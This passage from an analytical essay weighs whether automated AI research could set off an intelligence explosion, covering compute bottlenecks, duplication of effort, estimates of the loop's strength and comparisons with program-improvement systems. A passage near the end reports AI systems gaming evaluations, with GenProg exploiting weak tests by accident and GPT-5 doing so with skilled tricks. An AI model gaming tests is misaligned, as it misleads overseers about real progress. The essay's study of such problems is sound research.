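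Hanson expected gradual progress, shared among many parties. In *Fund UberTool?*, his opening essay in the debate with Yudkowsky, he counted at most three bursts in which tools improved one another enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. Some results on program improvement fit this view. The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun built on methods that other contestants had published, and compilers got faster again when engineers invented a new tool.

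The best reply to Hanson is that people did the research in all of his historical cases, so we have no historical evidence of what happens when the tools do it. The NanoGPT contest also requires entrants to share their code, while AI companies can keep their methods and strongest models to themselves. Gains could therefore stay within a few companies even if each company's progress is gradual.

### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

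Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better software alone could plausibly cause an intelligence explosion. They expect that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, companies will be able to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress would then be much faster than today, even if it did not accelerate further.

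How far software efficiency could rise is partly a guess. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes it could rise by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. The NanoGPT speedrun's 35-fold gain is about one and a half factors of ten. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects more generally that such predictions rest on growth assumptions without enough support.

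A more specific objection is that researchers also need computing power for experiments, which the standard equation leaves out. Economists often combine the two inputs in a formula such as

R = (a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here R is the total research effort, K is the computing power for experiments and L is labor, all relative to today's levels. The weight of K is a, and ρ describes how easily labor can replace experiments. If ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as labor grows, so R can't exceed a^(1/ρ) times K. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the limit is 2⁵ = 32 times K. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 for the same ρ.

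Amdahl's law is the case where ρ = −1. The table shows research effort with fixed computing power and a = 0.5.

| Research labor | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 times | 2 times |

The first two columns are still close together with ten times as much labor, so today's speedups are poor evidence of whether there is a limit at higher amounts. Data from before AI did much research don't settle it either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) analyzed four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024 and found that labor could readily replace computing power in one analysis, but not in a second that allowed for the growing size of leading models.

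A shortage of computing power can prevent acceleration even without a fixed limit. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill assume that when labor and computing power increase together, computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in research effort. Doubling labor alone then raises research effort by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26%. Under this assumption, the effective r falls to about a third of its former value, which is below 1 on their figures. They suggest testing the assumption by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

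Those who expect an explosion have two good replies. First, if the limit is a pace 30 times today's, a month of research would bring two and a half years of progress, so the limit might do little to prevent an explosion. Second, better software may reduce the resources experiments need, for example if smaller models can answer the same questions. This second point is probably the most important disagreement, and program improvement offers some evidence on it. The Mendel Gödel Machine gained more than its predecessor from the same number of test attempts, so better reasoning can replace some testing. But in *The RSI Tax*, checking still used most of the resources spent on improvement.

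Extra AI researchers may also duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second factory can double output, but a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds little. Copies of a single model could be especially prone to duplication. Some of the models that Gurkan and colleagues tested kept returning to the same few programs, and agents that shared a model often failed on the same tasks. If this is typical, λ would be lower for AI researchers than for people, though using different models and instructions might restore some variety.

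### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether AI's help is already enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which plays the role of r
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software gets more efficient

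The loop can sustain an acceleration if the product is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a return to research of 1. They estimate from past models that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An intelligence explosion then requires those points to roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

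The actual productivity gain per point seems to have been lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was unclear. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that is right, the gain was only about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

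Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) argues that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam refers to the same model but is more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues, whose 9% would have to rise by a factor of less than two. Under their other assumptions, Naam's range would mean AI makes researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. That is near the low end of the gains technical workers reported in a METR survey, which were 1.4 to 2 times.

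Both conclusions depend heavily on how fast AI software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the table shows the threshold that each implies if research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

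Under the highest estimate, 9% would already exceed the threshold. The return to research is also estimated by dividing two growth rates, a shortcut that gave a figure almost three times too high for Stockfish. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months.

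Naam also wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is the strongest evidence against that, although a single doubling does not show that the loop sustains itself. A recent rise also may not show up in an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has probably been growing. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, who both worked on the paper, write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

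Companies can also use the income from better AI to buy more chips. This second loop could sustain acceleration even if software alone could not, but it is slower because data centers and chip factories take time to build.

### Are program improvers a fair comparison?

Most of the older systems used fixed rules to propose changes and could not identify a program's purpose, which probably explains why they ran out of improvements.

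Early writers on self-improving AI did not expect systems like EURISKO to take off. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the Interconnects site, quotes an early description of "seed AI", a program meant to improve itself. In that description, the benefits begin only once the program has some intelligence to apply, and true recursive self-improvement comes later. EURISKO's stall is therefore weak evidence against an explosion led by much more capable systems. Agents built on language models can read code, explain a failure and write themselves a new tool.

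Newer systems are a closer comparison, but most keep the model frozen, which may limit the programs they can find. An AI laboratory also retrains its models, so a scaffold that stops improving doesn't show that the laboratory will stop improving too.

One limit on program improvement seems likely to apply to recursive self-improvement too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of model development much more than others, especially the parts where results are easy to check. This could cause a "growth spurt" that ends when the easy parts reach their limits. A GPU kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. ATLAS came even closer to its limit on one machine. A more intelligent improver might reach such a limit sooner, but it would have to find a different algorithm or redesign the chip to get past it.

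Dependence on a reliable score also carries over, because it doesn't come from a lack of understanding. GenProg exploited weak tests by accident, while GPT-5 did so with tricks that took some skill at programming. The growth equation ignores this problem, since it counts every gain as real. Suppose instead that the real share of each gain shrinks in proportion to A^(−γ), as genuine improvements get rarer and false ones get harder to detect. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β−γ), and acceleration requires

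λ > β + γ

In the example with r = 1.3, λ is 0.65 and β is 0.5, so a γ of 0.15 is enough to stop the acceleration. At that value, the real share falls by only about 10% each time efficiency doubles.

Nobody has measured γ, and it could be negative, since better AI may also write better tests and find more faults. But in the kitchen-robot experiment, only people could repair the evaluator. If that work stays with people, it becomes a bottleneck as everything else gets faster.

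Scores are also much more reliable for some tasks than for others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. Progress on narrow abilities could accelerate without the broader ones, because an agent can time a kernel or measure a model's prediction error within hours. A company's strategy or a new medical treatment may take years to evaluate, so progress there could be much slower. Faster progress on narrow tasks might still spread to broader ones, for example if an agent discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.
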